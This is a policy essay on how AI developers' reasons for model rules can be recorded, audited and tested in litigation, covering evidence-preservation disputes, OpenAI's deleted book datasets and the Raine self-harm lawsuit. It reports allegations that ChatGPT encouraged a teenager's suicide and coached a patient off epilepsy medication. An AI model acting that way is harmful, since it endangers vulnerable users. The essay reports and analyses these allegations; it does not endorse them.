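Judge James Donato went further in a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, brought over Google's app store. 9to5Mac quotes him calling Google's failure to keep internal messages "deeply troubling". In 2023 he told the jury that it could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic, although it isn't publicly known how much the instruction affected the verdict.

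Lawyers can also keep a company's messages from people entitled to see them. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the plaintiffs complained that personal lawyers for Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had screened the two men's texts for privacy before OpenAI's own lawyers looked for relevant ones, and that OpenAI had withheld too much as a result. Wang (2025), the magistrate judge, partly granted their motion for a new search. She rejected a similar complaint by OpenAI about one of the newspapers suing it.

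### Disappearing messages at Musk's companies

In August 2025 X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that building ChatGPT into the iPhone had unfairly shut out Grok. In a brief filed on 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence. The brief relied heavily on a sworn statement by xAI's chief financial officer from April to July 2025, who now works for OpenAI.

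According to his statement, xAI's leaders discussed business almost entirely on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Musk set his messages to disappear within a week, and later told employees to use XChat, a similar service run by X. Executives' messages disappeared sooner when the information was more sensitive. He also said he didn't recall anyone at xAI telling him to keep documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

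An opponent made these allegations through a witness it employs, and a company can have innocent reasons for deleting messages, such as fear of hackers. OpenAI had asked the plaintiffs to admit that their staff used such tools to discuss matters relevant to the lawsuit. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs denied this, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody would be aware of messages that no longer existed. Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, which lists the news service's reports on the case up to 13 May 2026, includes no report of a ruling on the accusation.

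In an earlier case, over Musk's purchase of Twitter, a Delaware court found in 2022 that people whose messages Musk had to produce had probably let Signal delete relevant ones. OpenAI quotes this finding.

On 13 May, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) ordered the plaintiffs, X and xAI, to finish handing over their XChat and text messages by 3 June. It also ordered them to produce relevant documents from Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, but made no finding about destroyed evidence. X and xAI objected, but 9to5Mac reports that Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order because there was reason to believe that Musk might be conducting X or xAI business from those accounts. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September xAI dropped its claims against Apple but not those against OpenAI.

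Pittman's ruling is useful for designing a duty to keep records. A duty that covers only the developer's own systems will miss an instruction that the owner sends from another company's account. The duty should cover the people who make the decisions, whichever account they use.

OpenAI itself faces a similar accusation in a trade secret suit brought by Apple. According to Asianet Newsable's *Apple Accuses OpenAI Of Destroying Evidence In Trade Secret Suit*, Apple alleges that a former Apple engineer at OpenAI told a colleague to destroy evidence and that she agreed. Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026) reports that Apple also complained that OpenAI had "only recently" handed over the laptop the engineer used. OpenAI disputes Apple's case and has asked the court to dismiss it.

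### When a company will write candidly

A company will write down its real reason if the expected loss from disclosure, plus the cost of writing, is less than the expected loss from having no record. An expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose again that the real reason for the manifesto rule is the executive's fear. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a dispute in which someone demands the record, and it has three choices.

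Suppose a company has a 20% chance of facing a dispute in which any record of its reasons would come out. A candid record costs $2,000 to write and would lose the company $300,000 in business if it came out, so its expected cost is 0.2 × $300,000 + $2,000, or $62,000. Having no record would raise suspicion and cost the company $100,000 in a dispute, so the expected cost is 0.2 × $100,000, or $20,000.

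The company could also write a polished record that mentions only misquotation, which would cost $10,000 in legal fees. In a dispute, there is a 10 percent chance that someone proves the record false, which would cost the company $1 million. If the chance of a dispute is 20 percent, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $10,000, or $30,000.

So the company writes nothing. Two rule changes might persuade it to be candid. An adverse inference would raise the loss from a missing record to $400,000. Limited protection, under which only an auditor reads the candid record, would reduce the loss from that record to $80,000.

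| Rules | Candid record | Polished record | No record | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | $62,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | No record |
| Adverse inference | $62,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | Polished record |
| Adverse inference, and a 30 percent chance of catching a false record | $62,000 | $70,000 | $80,000 | Candid record |
| Protection for candor | $18,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | Candid record, barely |
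| Protection and adverse inference | $18,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | Candid record |

An adverse inference from missing records makes it riskier for a company to record nothing than to record its real reasons, but a well-written lie may still be safer than either. If regulators punished missing records and did nothing else, this company would hire lawyers to write a false record. The inference works only if someone also checks the records against what the company did, or if recording the real reasons becomes less dangerous.

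If the team's real reason were misquotation, a candid record would cost little more than the $2,000 it takes to write, so the company would write one even without special rules. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a company that normally keeps records has none for a controversial rule. But busy people also forget, so the company should have a chance to show that this happened.

### Whether giving reasons slows everything down

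Even honest officials may write too much if they fear a hostile reader. Thomas McGarity argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that demanding judicial review had made American rulemaking slow and rigid. Agencies tried to answer every possible objection in advance, and became reluctant to start new rules or revise old ones. Some turned to informal policy statements, which need less justification. If he is right, a strict duty to explain formal decisions can lead an agency to make more decisions informally.

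Repairing a rule after losing in court is slow. Flesch cites a finding that in a third of the D.C. Circuit's rulemaking cases between 1985 and 1995, agencies took more than five years to respond to a remand. She also quotes Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who studied car safety regulation and called it "surely naive" to expect agencies to repair rejected rules quickly.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied ordinary rules rather than only those that went wrong, using the Department of the Interior's regulations from 1950 to 1990. They found that the department could still issue many rules fairly quickly, and found only weak evidence that added procedure had slowed it much. These findings make general paralysis unlikely, but the study could not count the rules that officials never attempted because the work looked too daunting.

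The longer a record takes to write, the more reason a developer has to avoid writing it. Suppose a team makes 50 important changes a year. One-page records that take half an hour each would use 25 hours of staff time. If lawyers turned each record into a two-day project, the same changes would use 100 working days, and the team would have a strong incentive to call most of them unimportant.

### What the remedies cost

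American courts can already draw an adverse inference from lost electronic evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which OpenAI quotes in its brief, a judge may presume that the lost information was unfavorable only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of it. If the loss harmed the opponent but the party had no such intent, the judge may order only what is needed to cure the harm. The rule covers evidence that someone had a duty to preserve for a lawsuit. It does not require a company to create a record, so it does not reach a team that decides everything by telephone.

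An auditor could apply a broader inference if the developer had promised to record its value rules. She should infer only that the company can't support the reason it now gives, not that a critic's worst theory is true. This would still sometimes be unfair to a small company, which might lack a record only because the one employee who kept them carefully was ill that week.

Protecting candid records harms outsiders more. A customer who lost money because of the rule might be unable to use the best evidence of why the company adopted it. A company could also put an embarrassing test result in its protected record and then claim that the result was protected too. To prevent this, the protection should cover only the written reasons, not the underlying facts or earlier messages. It should also end if the record turns out to be false. A contract with an auditor can't stop a court from demanding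 the record, so strong protection would probably need a statute.

Keeping more messages makes deletion harder but threatens privacy. In 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs, including conversations that users wanted to delete. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "invasive", and that Wang said it was not permanent and would not make users' data public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that a second judge left the order in place in June. A duty to keep messages about value rules could be much narrower. It could cover only the few people who decide those rules, for perhaps two years, and exclude users' conversations.

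Oral decisions are the hardest to deal with. The developer could require Ann, Bill and Carol to sign a statement that the record includes every reason they discussed, and the auditor could occasionally interview them separately. These checks take staff time and depend on memory, but to deceive the auditor, all three would have to remember the same false story. Some employees will also refuse to sign a statement they know is untrue, even if they would have kept quiet about a telephone call.

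Thorlin proposes a penalty for agencies caught giving pretextual reasons. If challengers present signs that the agency acted in bad faith, the court should let them look for more evidence. If they prove pretext, the court should overturn the rule, stop presuming that the agency acted properly, and review the same rule more strictly if the agency issues it again. An auditor could treat an AI developer the same way. She may then reject an honest second decision because the first was dishonest, but the developer can avoid this by giving its real reasons the first time.

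### What a strategic record still commits its author to

Defenders of a recording duty can reply that even an insincere reason is useful if other people can check it. Suppose the team cites its misquotation figures to conceal the executive's fear. If a customer then shows that the error rate has fallen below the team's own limit, the company has to drop the rule or openly give a new reason. Ross's false reason also gave his challengers a specific claim to compare with his staff's emails.

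This is a good reply when the record is specific. It doesn't help users the model refused in the meantime, or anyone who wanted to know about the executive. It also fails if the team writes "to maintain quality", or lists four reasons and doesn't explain which ones matter. An auditor can test this without guessing at anyone's motives by asking what evidence would lead the company to drop the rule. If nobody can answer from the record, she should treat the rule as if it had no record.

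## What lawsuits reveal about developers' stated reasons

An auditor usually sees only what the developer agrees to show, but someone who sues the developer can ask a judge to make it hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This stage, which American lawyers call discovery, is one of the most intrusive tests of a company's explanation, but a company can sometimes get through it without giving any reason.

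### How discovery works

Suppose the customer with the voter guide has a contract in which the developer promised to restrict the model only for safety or accuracy. If she sues over the manifesto rule, her case depends partly on why the developer made the rule.

The plaintiff starts by requesting every message, draft and test report about the rule. The developer has to search for them and hand over the relevant ones, even if they are embarrassing. She can then require the developer itself to testify. She lists the topics, and the developer picks a witness, who must find out what the developer knows about them and answer on its behalf. The witness can't avoid a question just by saying that a colleague handled the matter.

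The developer may withhold its lawyers' advice as privileged, but it normally has to list the withheld documents in a privilege log so that the plaintiff can dispute the claim of privilege. If she does, the judge may read the documents in private. The judge may also issue a protective order, which lets her lawyers read confidential files but not publish them.

People who challenge an agency's decision seldom get any of this, because the court normally considers only the administrative record. But they normally get the agency's stated reasons, whereas the customer can ask about the company's reasons only if those reasons are relevant to a claim or defense.

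### Why OpenAI deleted two sets of books

A long dispute in the copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how far discovery can go. The authors who sued wanted to know why the company had made a particular decision, though that decision concerned training data rather than a value rule.

According to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2018. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022.

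In March 2024 OpenAI's outside lawyers wrote to the authors that the company had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and had deleted them "due to their non-use". In April they wrote much the same to the court. Both letters were mainly about OpenAI's efforts to find documents, including surviving copies of the datasets. OpenAI later recovered copies, though the authors say they are incomplete.

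On 29 January 2025 the authors questioned Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer OpenAI had chosen as its witness. He said lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel then cited privilege and told him not to answer further questions about it. In May OpenAI told the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, that it would not stop the authors from exploring non-use as a cause, so she ordered another round of testimony. The authors asked for all the reasons, "including 'non-use'". Three days later, on 13 June, OpenAI withdrew its two letters and replaced them with versions that left the phrase out. In July Trinh said who had taken part in the decision and when, but not why they had made it. OpenAI then wrote that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

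In a later brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that "non-use" was never one of its reasons. It said non-use had only prompted the discussion, since the company had stopped using the datasets before it deleted them. Most people would read "deleted due to their non-use" as a reason. But outside lawyers wrote the phrase in passing in letters about something else, so it may have been careless rather than deceptive.

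### Whether OpenAI had lost its privilege

On 24 November 2025 Wang ruled, on three grounds, that OpenAI had waived its privilege over communications from 2022 about the reasons for the deletion, and over those that mentioned LibGen. On 6 February 2026 Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the litigation, rejected all three grounds and set her order aside.

Wang's first ground was that a company may not reveal the helpful part of its lawyers' advice and hide the rest. OpenAI claimed that all its reasons were privileged but had disclosed one of them, non-use, so Wang concluded that it had to disclose the others. Stein answered that citing non-use revealed no legal advice. A company can't waive privilege by disclosing something that was never privileged.

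Her second ground was that OpenAI had made a "moving target" of its privilege claims. It had left non-use on the court's docket for 15 months, then claimed privilege over every reason, later said the authors could ask about non-use, and finally withdrew the letters. Stein thought OpenAI had claimed all along that its communications with its lawyers were privileged. He called some of its later wording "inartful" and said its counsel had been wrong to stop Trinh from answering a question about non-privileged facts, but he did not think these faults justified removing the privilege. His ruling concerned what OpenAI had said about privilege, and a jury may still treat a company's shifting explanations as a sign of pretext.

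The third ground concerned OpenAI's state of mind. The authors accused the company of infringing their copyrights willfully, and OpenAI denied it. Wang reasoned that a company that denies acting willfully is claiming to have acted in good faith, so the authors should see what its lawyers had told it. Stein held that denying willfulness is different from claiming good faith. The authors have to prove willfulness, so OpenAI can deny it without offering evidence. A good-faith defense would require OpenAI to offer evidence that it believed its conduct was lawful. The difference affects damages, because a court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement but can limit them to $200 per infringement if a good-faith defense succeeds. If neither side can prove what it needs to, damages fall between the two.

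OpenAI told Stein that it would not offer a good-faith defense. It can still argue that its copying was fair use and dispute the facts the authors use to show willfulness. But if it asks employees to testify that they thought the downloads were legal, it risks having to disclose what its lawyers told them. This seems fair to both sides, because OpenAI keeps its lawyers' advice private but can't benefit from an explanation the authors have had no chance to test.

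The public learns less from lawsuits. According to OpenAI's brief, the authors learned who downloaded the books, who discussed deleting them and when, and how staff deleted them. More than three years after the deletion, they still had no right to learn the reason for it.

OpenAI may have deleted the books for a reason other than hiding evidence. Wang privately read a sample of the documents and refused to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that help someone commit or conceal a crime or fraud, and Stein agreed with her. Neither ruling proves that the motive was innocent. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out that in a similar lawsuit Judge Alsup faulted Anthropic for *keeping* such books in a permanent library, while Wang thought that deleting them might be evidence of willfulness. A lawyer in 2022 could have had a respectable reason to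 recommend deletion.

Stein's first point suggests that developers can write down their reasons with little danger to their privilege if they write carefully. If a lawyer warned the manifesto team about lawsuits, the team could record "A party could sue us over a false quotation" without repeating the advice. The February test results would not become privileged just because someone sent them to a lawyer.

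### Three versions of a rule on self-harm

Another lawsuit concerns a value rule directly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August and amended their complaint in October to allege that the company had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users talking. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

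OpenAI had published its rules, so anyone can compare the versions. The oldest were guidelines for the people who graded ChatGPT's answers. Fortune (2023) reports that they were dated July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them in December, soon after ChatGPT's release. The company discussed them publicly in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The next two versions are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), dated 8 May, and *Model Spec* (2025), dated 12 February.

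| | July 2022 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" (quoted by Ostrovsky) | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | The same words |
| Continuing to talk | Refuse | "should not change or quit the conversation" | "should never change or quit the conversation" |
| Offering help | Not in the quoted line | Encourage the user to seek support, and give crisis resources when applicable | Similar, and always advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger |
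| Where the ban on encouragement appears | Not in the quoted line | Among the rules that users can't override | Under "risky situations", not under disallowed content |

The family is right that the published instructions first told the model to refuse and later told it to continue the conversation. In the 2025 version, one example of a wrong answer to someone who mentions suicide is saying "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" and changing the subject.

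The size of this change depends on what the 2022 refusal covered. TechYes, which carries a copy of a news report on the guidelines, lists "incitement to self-harm" among the content the guidelines prohibited ChatGPT from producing. If ChatGPT had to refuse only requests for such content, OpenAI had not told it to end every conversation with a suicidal user.

*News Alert* (2025), a press sheet for the family's side, goes further than the texts support. In the May 2024 document, the ban on encouraging self-harm was a rule that users could not override, while the instruction to stay in the conversation was only a default. The press sheet reverses this ranking, calling the instruction the "primary directive" and the ban a secondary one. It also claims that in February 2025 OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to taking care in risky situations and trying to prevent imminent harm. But the ban kept its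 wording and had the same level of authority as the rule on copyright, although self-harm was missing from the list of disallowed content, as the family says. Ostrovsky reports both facts.

None of this shows that the rules were good. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told Ostrovsky that they were contradictory, because ChatGPT had to keep the conversation going without enabling self-harm. A skilled counselor does both, but a chatbot might not manage it over hundreds of messages. The written rules also don't show exactly when ChatGPT's training changed. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the *Model Spec* in that form, although it had based parts on documents already in use.

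### Why OpenAI changed the rule

The family says the motive was to get people to use the product more. It points out that OpenAI published the May 2024 version five days before releasing GPT-4o, and alleges that the company had cut months of safety testing to a week to beat Google. It also says that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April, and that the share of chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent.

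Those figures are alarming, but they don't show what OpenAI wanted. They cover only one user, and they don't prove that the February rule caused the increase, since a boy whose crisis was getting worse might have turned to the chatbot more often anyway.

OpenAI did state a purpose at the time, in the May 2024 document, which says ChatGPT should give people "a space" to "feel heard and understood" and encourage them to get support. This is believable, because a flat refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. But a company that also wanted longer conversations could have written the same sentence. The document doesn't explain why OpenAI moved away from refusals, what evidence it had or which alternatives it considered. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* mostly explains what the whole document is for. *Helping people when they need it most* says the company trains ChatGPT to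 acknowledge users' feelings and direct them to crisis lines, which describes the rule more than it justifies the change.

In court, OpenAI has focused on what caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company as saying that, to the extent the harm had any single cause, it was his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. If a jury accepts that ChatGPT did not cause the death, OpenAI can win without explaining why it changed the rule.

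Discovery could produce better evidence of motive. The family's lawyers would want early drafts of the May 2024 text, comments from any mental health experts OpenAI consulted, and messages about how the change might affect usage. An expert's view of how to talk to suicidal people is not legal advice, so attorney-client privilege would not normally protect it. If the files showed that OpenAI was concerned about both users' welfare and how much they used the product, the jury would have to weigh mixed motives.

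So far the case has produced little public evidence of this kind. On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined it with 11 other cases for joint management, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. The judge paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over, and barred motions about discovery in the meantime. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. The families were still in court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026. No reported ruling or trial has established why OpenAI changed the rule. The strongest evidence about the rule's wording came from documents OpenAI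 had published itself.

### Other lawsuits against AI developers

Another family has used the *Model Spec* in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned how to reduce her epilepsy medicine to zero over 25 days. They argue that OpenAI knew how to make a firm rule when it wanted one, because it gave its copyright rule more authority than its guidance on medical advice. The February 2025 *Model Spec* does give the copyright rule more authority.

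The ranking shows that OpenAI had a stricter option, but not why it chose the weaker one for medicine. It may have wanted hospitals to be able to build medical products on its models, or it may have given the matter little thought. The lawsuit's claims are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. Lawsuits like this may also give developers a reason to publish less detailed rules.

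Other cases, in which the claims are still only allegations, may eventually make internal documents public. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI over a murder and suicide proceed alongside the California cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that the states accuse the company of failing to protect vulnerable users, including children. xAI must also face a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. New Mexico claims that xAI ignored staff warnings, which could be especially revealing if they exist in writing.

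Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) explains that a judge sent Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to a jury to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission as a charity. Documents from that case may show what the founders wanted from the company, but not why staff later chose a particular rule for ChatGPT. The emails in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon are more relevant because they contain a developer's own dated reasons.

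### What discovery misses

Most value rules will never be subject to discovery. The customer whose voter guide stopped working may have lost a few hundred dollars, far less than a lawsuit costs, and without a promise in her contract she might have no legal claim. Lawsuits mostly produce evidence about deaths, serious injuries and valuable copyrights, and much less about why a model avoids a political subject or takes one side of a moral question.

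Lawsuits also produce evidence late. OpenAI published the disputed self-harm instructions in May 2024, and the Raine case was still unresolved in December 2026. By then OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from its consumer app. A clear answer about OpenAI's reasons would come too late for the people who had used that model, though it might affect how the company writes its next rule.

Many disputes end before the public learns anything. Anthropic settled the authors' case against it, and a company that settles usually doesn't have to explain its conduct at a trial. A protective order can keep documents secret even after the other side's lawyers have read them. That secrecy protects trade secrets and the private conversations of people who have died, but it can also leave customers believing an explanation that the developer knows was false.

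When documents come out, each side's lawyers choose which lines to quote. The press sheet in the Raine case interpreted OpenAI's rules more harshly than their text supports, and readers could discover this only because the full rules were public. If the rules had been sealed, the public would have had to choose between the family's summary and the company's.
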